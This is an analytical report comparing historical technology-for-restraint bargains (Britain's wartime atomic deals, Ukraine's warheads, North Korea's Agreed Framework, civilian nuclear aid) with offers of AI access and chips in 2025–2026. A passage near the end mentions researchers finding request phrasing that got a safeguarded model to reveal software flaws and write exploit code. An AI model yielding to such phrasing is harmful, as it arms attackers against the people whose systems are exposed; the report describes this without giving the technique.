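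The historian Lee (2022) traces what Britain did with this lead in *Crucial?*. Prime Minister Winston Churchill at first wanted "something very definite in return" for scientific secrets. But in the autumn of 1940 the government adviser Henry Tizard took many of them to Washington without conditions, and in 1941 the physicist Mark Oliphant passed on details of the MAUD work without official authority. In October 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt suggested that the two countries coordinate their bomb research or even conduct it jointly. Churchill replied coolly two months later.

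By June 1942, when Churchill asked to pool everything on equal terms, the Americans had overtaken British scientists and Roosevelt was no longer interested. Britain's chance of a near-equal partnership had lasted about eight months. The minister in charge of the British project warned that year that its knowledge was quickly losing its bargaining value. The Americans already had the most valuable part of it, and Britain could not take it back.

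In December 1942 James Conant, one of the scientists who oversaw the Manhattan Project, proposed cutting Britain out of most of it. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes his letter, in which he considered how the partners might respond. Canada might withhold heavy water, which would be a nuisance. The partners might also withhold uranium ore, which was more worrying because the United States was not yet sure of its own supply. Conant thought the project could cope with these losses and with British displeasure.

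Churchill won Roosevelt over in person, and they signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) that August. According to Lee, the price was Churchill's consent to an American commander for the landings in Normandy, so Britain bought its way back in with something unrelated to atomic research. The main terms were these:

- Neither country would use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent.
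- Scientists working on the same part of the project would exchange information fully.
- For the design and operation of large plants, the two sides would exchange information only through "ad hoc arrangements".
- Britain gave up any claim to post-war industrial and commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair.

Britain thus gained a veto over the American bomb, and formally agreed to its use against Japan in July 1945. But its share of any later wealth depended on the judgement of whoever was president. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, also used the wording on plants to withhold information about production from Britain, as his biographer Robert Norris explains in a comment on Wellerstein's article. Only one senior British scientist ever visited the plutonium works at Hanford, and only once.

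Britain sent about 30 scientists to the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and almost a third of those who stayed long-term led research groups. Another of the scientists, Klaus Fuchs, was spying for the Soviet Union, which justified Conant's worry about secrecy.

### A promise that outlived its author

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's family home, that full atomic collaboration "for military and commercial purposes" would continue after Japan's defeat until both sides agreed to end it (quoted by the State Department official Arneson in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*). When Roosevelt died seven months later, American officials had no authenticated copy of the agreement, and the secretary of war had to ask the British for a photocopy (U.S. State Department editorial note). Congress did not learn of the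 Quebec Agreement until 1947 (International Churchill Society, 2013).

In November 1945 the new leaders, Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, signed a memorandum with the Canadian prime minister that called for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Within months they were arguing about what the phrase meant. Truman later published part of the exchange in *Control of Atomic Weapons*.

Attlee argued that British scientists had helped the American project in the belief that what it learned would be freely available to Britain. Britain had meanwhile concentrated on radar and jet engines. He also complained that the Americans were happy to cooperate on uranium ore, where they gained most.

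Truman replied that nothing in the Quebec Agreement obliged the United States to help Britain build plants after the war. He had understood the new phrase to cover only basic science, and would not have signed if anyone had told him otherwise. He also thought it would look bad to help build another country's atomic plant just after the three governments had proposed international control. American officials added that the United Nations Charter requires states to register new treaties, so the governments could not quietly rewrite an arrangement that was still secret.

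On August 1, 1946, Truman signed the McMahon Act, which barred the government from passing technical information about atomic weapons and materials to any other country. British scientists still at Los Alamos lost access to reports they had been using freely.

Truman's reading of the Quebec Agreement is fairly sound, since Roosevelt and Churchill wrote it to finish the bomb during the war and left the plants to ad hoc arrangements. The Hyde Park note is much harder to reconcile with the McMahon Act, because Roosevelt had promised collaboration after the war and the United States ended it unilaterally. But the note was private, and the legislators who broke the promise did not know Roosevelt had made it.

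### Uranium, Britain's last bargaining chip

Britain still had ore because, from July 1946, it and the United States split new supplies evenly under a temporary arrangement. Britain had no large plants yet, so by late 1947 it had accumulated about 3,200 tons, while the American programme was running short.

This was leverage, and some Americans wanted to use aid to overcome it. According to Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Senator Arthur Vandenberg told the defence secretary in November 1947 that he would propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if it did not cooperate. Diplomats resisted the idea. In the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947), the under secretary of state, Robert Lovett, argued that no British government could sell its uranium for a sum that would do little to ease its financial crisis. The officials also agreed not to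 offer information in exchange for ore.

Britain wanted only modest help. Acheson's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that early in 1947 the diplomat Roger Makins said his country needed answers to some 12 or 14 specific technical problems, any of which might delay an operation by six months or more. Britain could have traded its ore for these answers in instalments.

Britain accepted much looser terms in the settlement of January 1948, called the modus vivendi. The United States received all the uranium produced in the Belgian Congo for two years and 250 tons already on the way to Britain. The British stockpile would shrink to a small fraction of its size. Britain also gave up its veto over the use of the bomb. In return, the two sides would exchange information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed.

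In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State*, Lovett (1948) told a congressional committee that the British negotiators had arrived with orders not to ship "a single pound". He said they changed their minds after the Americans explained that nobody in the West would be safe if American bomb production slowed. He also said of sharing information, "We stand to learn more than we give." Arneson later conceded that in practice the United States had shared less than Britain would have liked.

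In 1951 a member of Parliament complained that Britain had "handed over to America a great national asset" (Hansard 1951). The government had formally decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, and work was already under way. Its scientists had come home from Los Alamos with valuable but incomplete knowledge, and they tested a bomb in 1952. Congress loosened the McMahon Act in 1954, and full agreements followed in 1958 and 1959. Lee concludes that the strategy of building strength alone to become a serious partner eventually worked. Britain recovered through the knowledge it had kept, with some help from the shock of Soviet nuclear tests and little from the old promises.

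### Ukraine's warheads

The breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991 left 176 long-range missiles, 44 strategic bombers and some 1,900 strategic warheads in Ukraine. Moscow kept the launch codes, so Ukraine could not readily have fired the missiles. Its leverage was that it could refuse to hand over the warheads, which would have upset both Russia and the United States.

Ukraine's leverage was shrinking. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who worked on the negotiations, explains in Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* (2014) that Soviet warheads had short shelf lives and that Ukraine could not refurbish them or build new ones. Ukraine could have maintained a few for a time, at enormous cost. The other side also had reasons for distrust. American officials said President Leonid Kravchuk had twice agreed to disarm and then backed out, according to Deseret News' *3-Way Pact Sets Stage for Ukraine Disarmament*.

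In January 1994 Kravchuk, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin signed the Trilateral Statement. Under its annex, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994), Russia would deliver reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium within ten months, and Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia in the same period. Ukraine therefore risked only about a tenth of its arsenal in this first exchange. Ukrainian observers would watch the Russians dismantle the warheads.

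The arrangement cost the payers little. Russia made the fuel by diluting weapons uranium until it was suitable for power stations. The United States gave Russia $60 million to get started, as an advance on money it already owed under a contract to buy Russian uranium. Washington also promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling. Ukraine's debts for Russian oil and gas fell by hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the National Security Archive.

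The exchange went fairly smoothly. The last train of warheads reached Russia on June 1, 1996. American funding continued after that, and by 2001 the last missiles, silos and bombers were gone. The United States kept its promise after Ukraine had given up the warheads, although it still had its own interest in seeing the silos destroyed.

### What the assurances were worth

Ukraine had also asked for protection. In a record of the Moscow talks published by the National Security Archive, one speaker promises "full guarantees of security". Ukraine received a weaker promise because a guarantee would have meant something like an alliance, which none of the other powers was prepared to offer (Euromaidan Press, 2014). Russia, the United States and Britain also required Ukraine to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and so renounce nuclear weapons, before they signed the Budapest Memorandum on December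 5, 1994.

The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. The memorandum set no penalty for breaking these promises. The powers also promised to seek help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council if an aggressor used or threatened to use nuclear weapons, but Russia can veto the council's resolutions.

By June 1996 Ukraine had no warheads left to withhold. Russia and the United States reaffirmed the assurances in 2009 (Polskie Radio, 2025). Russia imposed trade sanctions in 2013 to stop Ukraine from signing an agreement with the European Union, annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

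Russia denies that it broke its promises. President Vladimir Putin suggested in March 2014 that the change of government in Kyiv had produced a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing binding. His foreign minister later argued that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons. Neither defence is convincing, because a change of government does not cancel a state's agreements and the memorandum explicitly includes commitments on borders and the use of force.

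Ukraine did not register the memorandum with the United Nations until October 2, 2014, more than six months after losing Crimea, according to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum on Security Assurances in Connection with Ukraine's Accession to the Treaty* (1994). The United States and Britain sent Ukraine large amounts of weapons after 2022, but the memorandum did not require them to.

Ukraine may still have been right to give up the warheads. Pifer, writing weeks before the annexation, argued that keeping them would have brought intense Russian pressure and left Ukraine to face it alone, without the Western aid and partnerships it went on to receive. Some Ukrainians opposed the deal even in 1994, and the leader of one opposition group called it a shameful surrender. Both views are compatible with a narrower criticism, that Ukraine carefully tied the transfer of warheads to fuel deliveries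 but held none back to secure the assurances. It could have kept the last few hundred until it got something more solid than the memorandum, such as more money, but their value was falling every year.

### North Korea's Agreed Framework

In 1994 North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon, two larger ones under construction and a plant that could extract plutonium from used fuel. It had just removed about 8,000 fuel rods from the small reactor. The rods held enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs, and the Clinton administration was considering an attack on the site. In October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, which spread their obligations over about a decade.

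| Stage | North Korea | United States and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| First months | Freeze the reactors and the plutonium plant, and admit inspectors | Begin oil deliveries and relax trade restrictions |
| Every year | Maintain the freeze | Deliver 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil |
| When much of the first new reactor is ready | Let inspectors investigate past plutonium production | Deliver the key nuclear components |
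| Completion, with a target date of 2003 | Give up the fuel rods and dismantle the old plants | Complete two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bombs |

The oil was an early payment that nobody could take back once North Korea had burned it, but each year's delivery depended on the freeze. The reactors were promised for later and were worth far more. They were estimated to cost $4.6 billion, most of which South Korea was to pay.

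The deal collapsed within months of October 2002, when the American diplomat James Kelly went to Pyongyang and accused North Korea of secretly working on enriched uranium, a second route to a bomb. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments in December. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and restarted the small reactor. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. The new reactors were about a third complete when the project ended.

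The American account is that North Korea cheated. In the Agreed Framework it had reaffirmed a 1992 declaration by the two Koreas that banned uranium enrichment, but by the late 1990s it was acquiring enrichment equipment. Pakistan's president later wrote that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had supplied North Korea with about two dozen centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Kelly's delegation reported that North Korean officials had admitted to the enrichment programme.

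North Korea says the United States broke its side first. Oil often arrived late because Congress, which Republicans won less than three weeks after the signing, was slow to provide the money. Washington kept many of its sanctions until 2000. Builders poured the first concrete for the reactors in August 2002, only months before the target year of 2003. The United States had also agreed to give formal assurances that it would not threaten North Korea with nuclear weapons, but in January 2002 President George W. Bush placed the country in an "axis of evil". North Korea denied admitting anything to Kelly and said it had only claimed a right to nuclear weapons.

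Both accounts are largely true, and neither settles who broke the deal first. North Korea caused some of the delay by sending a submarine with commandos to the South in 1996 and firing a missile over Japan in 1998, both of which interrupted the work. But American intelligence officials conceded in 2007 that they had only moderate confidence in how far the enrichment effort had progressed. North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a hall of centrifuges in 2010, which confirmed that it had a programme by then but not how large it had been in 2002. Each government delivered less after it had reasons to think the other was not delivering.

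The freeze held for eight years. American officials had estimated that the larger reactors would eventually make enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, and North Korea never finished them. The United States spent roughly $400 million on oil and related costs, which looks cheap even in hindsight. But the 8,000 fuel rods stayed in North Korea throughout, under inspectors' seals. When the deal collapsed, North Korea needed only to break the seals to get at the rods, and within months it announced that it had extracted the plutonium.

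### What the partners kept

| Partner | Received early and kept | Promised for later and lost | Leverage when the promise failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Its scientists' knowledge from Los Alamos | Post-war collaboration, a veto over the bomb | Uranium ore, until 1948 |
| Ukraine | Reactor fuel, debt relief, money for dismantling | Respect for its borders, no force or coercion | No warheads after June 1996 |
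| North Korea | About 3.5 million tons of oil | Two reactors, normal relations | The fuel rods, still in the country |

The partners kept what they had already used or learned. Nobody asked Ukraine to return the fuel. Under the McMahon Act, the United States stopped sharing new information and took away documents, but the British physicists who had gone home still knew how to build a bomb.

Larger and more durable kinds of wealth may be less safe. In March 2022 Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, the largest in Europe and one of the plants for which Ukraine had needed reactor fuel. A leader can take back a power station if it is willing to invade. Fuel that has already been used to make electricity is safer from seizure, but it is worth much less to a country that must plan for decades.

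Because North Korea kept the nuclear capability it was bargaining with, it could cheat at little risk, and it recovered most easily when its deal broke down. Ukraine gave up its warheads for good, which made its side of the bargain the most reliable but left it with nothing to withhold when Russia broke the assurances. A leading AI power would prefer a partner in Ukraine's position, and partners who know this history will ask for more in return.

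The promises failed for different reasons, so no single remedy would have saved them all. If Roosevelt had put his pledge before Congress, it might have bound Truman. That would not have helped Ukraine, because Russia openly reaffirmed its assurances and broke them anyway. The reactors promised to North Korea depended on years of funding and construction by several governments, any of which could cause a delay that looked like bad faith.

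### How far the cases reach

These cases are famous partly because the promises were broken, so they are weak evidence of how often such promises fail. Kazakhstan and Belarus received the same assurances as Ukraine in separate memoranda, and Russia has attacked neither. The Blinken OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum* mentions these memoranda. Both countries have stayed much closer to Moscow than Ukraine has, which may explain their safety better than the assurances do.

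It is also uncertain how much restraint the early payments bought. Ukraine might have given up its decaying warheads for less. North Korea maintained the plutonium freeze while it accepted the oil, but apparently began working on another route to the bomb. The sums were small. Half a million tons of fuel oil cost tens of millions of dollars a year in the 1990s, while a rival in an AI race might refuse everything the leader could pay. Britain had mostly been the one to give in advance, by sharing its research, so its case is better evidence about accepting promises than about receiving money.

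None of the payers was about to become overwhelmingly strong through technology. The United States came closest in 1945, when it alone had the bomb, but it still needed other countries' ore and its monopoly lasted four years. Britain could use those years and a few more to build its own bomb, then negotiate again from a stronger position. If a leading AI power became dominant, its partners would not have that second chance. The leader might also be able to reach things that the McMahon Act and the Russian army could not.

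## Nuclear technology as payment, and what spread

Three cases are too few to show how often technology given as payment later helps the partner build a weapon. Civilian nuclear technology provides many more cases, because the nuclear powers shared it with dozens of countries from the 1950s onward, partly in return for restraint. Political scientists have compared the countries that received it with those that did not, and they disagree about its effect, largely because they counted different kinds of help.

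### What the nuclear powers offered

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that nuclear countries share their technology for medicine, farming and electricity. Under the programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied small research reactors with uranium to run them and trained foreign scientists. Recipients promised not to use this help for weapons, but the promise did not cover bombs built with materials from elsewhere.

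The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, required more. States without nuclear weapons that joined agreed never to acquire them and to let IAEA inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information".

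Scholars disagree about whether this was an exchange. Swango, in a 2014 study of the treaty, argues that the United States did not commit itself to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons, and points out that it was willing to help some states that stayed outside. Stafford and Trager reply with the history of the negotiations. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a treaty that only banned the spread of weapons. Other countries, including some that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade, objected to a permanent division between nuclear "haves" and "have-nots". The superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967. They added the articles on sharing, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968.

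Both sides can be right, because the promise of help may have been necessary to win support for the treaty without obliging anyone to deliver much. Article IV sets no quantity, price or date, so a country that joined and received nothing would have struggled to prove a breach.

The exchange became more definite after 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Most major suppliers then began to require recipients to join nonproliferation agreements, according to research by Gibbons that Stafford and Trager cite, and the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join the NPT. In 1978 the United States went further and refused nuclear exports to any country that did not accept inspections of all its nuclear sites, including those that Americans had not supplied.

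That law also showed how a supplier can change the terms after a customer has built its power stations. The United States had agreed in 1963 to fuel India's Tarapur plant for three decades, but it stopped after the law passed. India avoided a shutdown because France was willing to take over the supply in the early 1980s.

### Reactors and fuel plants

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Most power reactors use uranium that contains 3 to 5 percent of the isotope uranium-235, while a bomb typically needs about 90 percent. An enrichment plant can produce either, depending on how long its operators keep processing the uranium. Plutonium forms inside a reactor as the fuel burns, but it stays in the radioactive used fuel until a reprocessing plant extracts it. A country with a nuclear power station but no enrichment or reprocessing plant is therefore still some way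 from a bomb.

Some American nuclear cooperation agreements require the partner to give up making nuclear fuel. The United Arab Emirates gave up the right to do so in 2009 in return for American nuclear cooperation. Taiwan later accepted the same condition, which became known as the "Gold Standard". Cleary reports in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* that a senior American official disliked the name because it implied that other agreements fell short.

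Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied what happened when suppliers did provide sensitive nuclear assistance, defined as helping to design or build a weapon, supplying a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or helping with an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Twelve countries received such assistance between 1958 and 1997. The data cover 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. The statistical model estimates how likely a country without nuclear weapons is to acquire them in a given year, controlling for wealth, industry, military rivalries, nuclear-armed allies, type of government and trade.

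Kroenig estimated that sensitive nuclear assistance made a country about eight times as likely to acquire the bomb. The estimate is very uncertain, and its standard error implies a range from about twice to 28 times as likely. Only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. When he removed any two of these three from the data, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

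Deciding which countries count as recipients also takes judgement. The list leaves out Britain and the Soviet Union, even though British scientists learned things at Los Alamos and the Soviets had spies there.

A larger difficulty is that countries that want a bomb seek help, so help and bombs would often occur together even if the help made no difference. Kroenig dealt with this partly by comparing only the 18 countries that had weapons programmes. Among them, those that received sensitive assistance were about four times as likely to succeed in a given year. Kroenig also matched recipients with similar countries that had received nothing, which raised the estimate to about 13 times as likely. Matching can account for differences in wealth or rivalries, but not for how badly each government wanted a bomb.

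Suppliers also choose whom to help. In *Exporting the Bomb* (2009), Kroenig found that strategic motives, not economic ones, explained sensitive nuclear assistance. Suppliers tended to help countries that shared an enemy with them. The Soviet Union helped China partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland. Such suppliers were strengthening a friend and were sometimes content for it to have the bomb. The eightfold figure is therefore a poor estimate of the risk when a leader pays for restraint and monitors how the partner uses the payment.

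French aid to Israel and Chinese aid to Pakistan are evidence of what transferred nuclear technology could do. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and one small research reactor. France then built it a much larger reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers attend French tests. Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967. When China supplied enrichment technology to Pakistan in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was working and passed on practical skills that could not be learned from designs alone.

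### Whether ordinary civilian help is dangerous too

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. It found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or providing reactors. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

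In Kroenig's data, by contrast, countries that had received help to build a research or power reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, and the difference was statistically significant in some versions of the model. Kroenig suggested that the NPT bargain might be working, with countries giving up the chance of a bomb in exchange for reactors. The following year Kroenig was one of four scholars who responded to Fuhrmann in a published *Correspondence* (2010), and Fuhrmann replied.

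The two results differ partly because Fuhrmann counted agreements. More than 20 countries signed agreements on nuclear power and never began building a power reactor. A government considering a bomb has good reason to sign many agreements, so the number it signs may reflect its ambitions as well as the technology it received. Fuhrmann supported the statistics with short histories of India and Pakistan, but these can show the order of events only in those two countries.

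Kroenig's result on reactors may have the opposite bias. If suppliers preferred to build reactors for countries they trusted, the recipients were less likely to want a bomb in the first place. Neither study can fully separate the effect of the help from the reasons for giving it. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009) found very little evidence that concern about the spread of weapons decided who received civilian help. Suppliers gave much of it as a favour to friendly countries, not in exchange for their restraint.

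The IAEA runs its own aid programme. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) found that countries receiving the agency's help with the nuclear fuel cycle, meaning the production and handling of fuel, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This fits Kroenig's view that the kind of help matters. It is also awkward for the IAEA, whose inspectors look for signs of weapons programmes.

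### What Miller found about power stations

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) addresses a narrower question. It leaves out agreements and research reactors, and compares countries that were operating or building nuclear power stations with countries that were not.

| Comparison | With power reactors, working or under construction | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, 1954–2000 | 0.51 percent | 0.20 percent |
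| Countries that sought a bomb and got one, since 1954 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| American intelligence reports that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8 percent | 51.5 percent |
| Chance of American sanctions in a given year, while seeking a bomb | 29 percent | 8.9 percent |

The higher rate in the top row, which appears to support Fuhrmann, comes from only about four new weapons programmes. One was in Iran, which had suspended work on its reactor during its war with Iraq. If only working reactors count, the order reverses. Countries with working reactors then have a 0.17 percent yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.25 percent for the rest.

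Miller then ran nine statistical models, some of which allowed for income, industry, alliances and military disputes. Countries with nuclear power were less likely to seek a bomb in seven of them, but the effect was not statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level in any model. In one of the other two, nuclear power raised the odds of starting a weapons programme by 40 percent, while a developed industry multiplied them by seven. Miller acknowledged that such rare events make any effect hard to detect. A modest increase in risk therefore remains possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

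To see which came first, Miller tested whether having reactors in one year predicted a weapons programme in the next, and also checked the dates. Of the seventeen countries that sought nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2009, only five had begun work on a power reactor beforehand. Only Argentina had one running, and scholars doubt that it ever wanted a bomb. In France, South Africa, South Korea, Taiwan and North Korea, the weapons programme came before the power reactors, so the reactors cannot have led those countries to want a bomb.

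The second row of the table is less reliable. It depends on treating North Korea as a country without nuclear power, although an American-led consortium had begun building reactors there under the 1994 agreement. Counting it as a country with nuclear power widens the gap to 50 percent against about 29 percent. But with other scholars' lists of weapons programmes, the advantage of having power stations mostly disappears or reverses.

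Scholars can reach opposite conclusions from such data because there have been so few nuclear weapons programmes. Miller cites a count by the political scientist Mark Bell, which found that by 2016 published studies had identified more than 30 factors that seemed to predict which countries would seek or acquire the bomb. Some of those apparent causes are probably due to chance.

Miller's result also does not show that the help Atoms for Peace mainly provided was harmless. Miller deliberately excluded research reactors, one of which produced the plutonium for India's 1974 explosion. Together, the studies make a strong case against transferring enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or weapon designs, and a weaker case for worrying about inspected power stations. The risk from research reactors and scientific training remains in dispute.

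### Why nuclear power could restrain a country

Miller explains the weak link by arguing that a power station helps a country build a bomb but also makes the country easier to watch and punish. Intelligence agencies can follow the programme's buildings, purchases and scientists. That probably explains why American analysts rarely underestimated weapons programmes in countries with nuclear power, although they overestimated almost half of them. These figures come from only 60 declassified reports, which may not be typical. Iraq, Israel and North Korea all made considerable progress in secret, without the attention that a nuclear power programme attracts.

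A power station also needs fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. The United States had understood the value of being a supplier since at least 1957, when a government report argued that American nuclear exports would help it enforce inspections abroad. It later kept enriched uranium cheap to steer buyers toward reactors that needed it.

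Sweden was one such buyer. In the late 1940s it planned its nuclear power programme partly to produce plutonium for a bomb. By 1963 its officials had decided that reactors running on American enriched uranium made more financial sense. Those reactors came with American inspections and produced plutonium less suited to weapons. Sweden had other reasons to give up its plans for a bomb, but its dependence on American supplies gave Washington a way to discourage them.

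The United States used this leverage more openly in Taiwan, which already had a weapons programme when it began building nuclear power stations in the 1970s. At a meeting in 1977, most Taiwanese officials argued for accepting American demands because nuclear plants would soon produce half of the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced similar threats, and Canada also refused to supply reactors unless Seoul gave up its reprocessing plans. Both governments abandoned their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. They also depended on the United States for defence and aid, so the fuel was only part of the pressure. France, by contrast, chose reactors that did not need foreign fuel, used them for both electricity and bombs, and faced no American sanctions.

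The reactors in Taiwan and South Korea stayed in those countries but depended on a foreign supplier for fuel. In terms of what a partner keeps, the reactor was a capability and the fuel was closer to access. This let the United States give something valuable and keep a means of enforcement. A partner aware of Taiwan's experience might ask for several years' fuel in advance or for a plant to make its own, and the plant is what a supplier is least willing to give. Iran has long argued that Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty entitles it to an enrichment plant, and the United States has rejected that reading.

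A nuclear fuel supplier has less power over customers who can buy elsewhere. Miller notes that the American share of the nuclear market has shrunk considerably, and cites studies suggesting that competing suppliers may lower their standards to win customers. A task force at Harvard's Belfer Center (2025) made reviving American nuclear exports one of five pillars of its plan to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

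### What carries over to AI

The closest equivalents in AI differ from the nuclear originals in ways that matter to both sides.

| Nuclear transfer | Nearest AI equivalent | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor with imported fuel | Data centre running a model that the leader controls | The leader can cut off the model at once, while a reactor can run for months on the fuel it has |
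| Enrichment plant | Advanced chips that the partner controls | Chips cannot make more chips, and they age within years |
| Weapon design | Model weights | Weights work as soon as someone loads them onto suitable chips, while a design is useless without bomb material |
| Training of scientists | Training methods and research skills | Little difference, since in both cases the partner cannot unlearn them |

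Inspectors can count uranium and plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as enough for a basic bomb, so its inspectors know roughly how much missing material should worry them. If a partner secretly copies model weights, the original file is still there, so inspectors have no missing material to detect. The copy may be in another country, and neither the leader nor an inspector can be sure that a deleted file was the last one. Advanced chips are more like uranium because they are physical objects that few companies make. A leader that wants to check how a partner uses a transfer would therefore do better to count chips than to track weights.

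Weights also do not run out, so a partner that has them does not need resupply the way Taiwan needed more fuel. They do become outdated as better models appear, so a leader could keep some influence by promising newer versions. That influence would be weaker than control over fuel, because the old model would keep working, and it would end if the partner could get an equally good model from another supplier.

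The nuclear bargain also depended on a fairly clear line between civilian and military uses. Governments could offer electricity while withholding the plants that make bomb material. A general-purpose AI model has no such line, since the same ability to find software flaws can help a bank protect its network or an attacker break into it. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but a partner that holds the weights can retrain it to comply. A narrow model that only predicts the weather or reads medical scans would be more like an inspected power station, but it would be worth much less to a partner that had to give up a serious AI programme.

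The nuclear powers had a lasting reason to keep their side of the bargain. Stafford and Trager cite a 2004 United Nations report estimating that at least 40 countries had the industry and science to build nuclear weapons at fairly short notice. NPT members can also leave the treaty with three months' notice, as North Korea did. The five recognised nuclear powers never became strong enough to stop caring whether other countries built bombs, so offering civilian technology remained useful to them long after 1968, whereas a dominant AI leader would no longer benefit from making such an offer.

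## AI access and chips offered to partners in 2025 and 2026

The United States has already begun to offer AI to other countries, mostly to win customers and allies and seldom in exchange for restraint. Some partners got access to American models, others signed declarations that promised them technology, and a few Gulf states gained permission to buy advanced chips. In June 2026 the American government cut off all foreign users from two of the most capable models in a single evening, which showed partners how quickly such an offer could end.

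### The June order

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release. The company said the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers could use such flaws to break into computers. From April, through a scheme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to chosen organisations so that they could repair their own systems first. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) counted 12 partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 unnamed organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also had access and published its results. Most other governments did not have access.

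By June Anthropic had extended access to health, power, water and communications organisations in more than 15 countries, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The company also made an offer to the European Union after weeks of talks. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes an agreement to let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, use the next version, Mythos 5.

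Anthropic released that version on June 9 in two forms that share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and was available to anyone. On June 12 the company received an export-control order. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

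The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

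The table follows the dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models | Anyone | A few Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | The order arrives | Nobody | Nobody |
| June 26 | The government approves a partial return | Nobody | Selected American organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls | Nobody until the next day | Selected American organisations |
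| July 1 | Fable 5 returns | Anyone | Selected American organisations, with talks about others |

The letter of June 12 gave no details of the danger. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to phrase requests that got Fable 5 to point out software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same task to several of its older models, two OpenAI models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could write the same code, a result in which it had an obvious interest. It also trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks making sure of the model's "alignment" with American interests.

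The EU lost its offer because of a dispute between Washington and an American company, though no foreign partner had broken any term. Washington asked foreign users for nothing in return for restoring the models, so this was not the blackmail that GovAI's report on benefit sharing describes. But it showed that one government department could end foreign access within hours, against the wishes of the company that had granted it. A partner's contract with an AI company offers no protection against such an order.

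Foreign customers probably had some protection because the government had to answer to American customers, who had also lost access to the models. That protection weakens once a company can tell American users from foreign ones. The June 26 approval covered only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, all of them American, and Fortune noted that it left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

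Foreign users kept what they had already made with the models. A water company that used Mythos to repair its software in May still had the repaired software in June, but it could no longer use Mythos to repair new flaws, which attackers keep looking for. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, which would have reduced the loss.

### Who counts as a trusted partner

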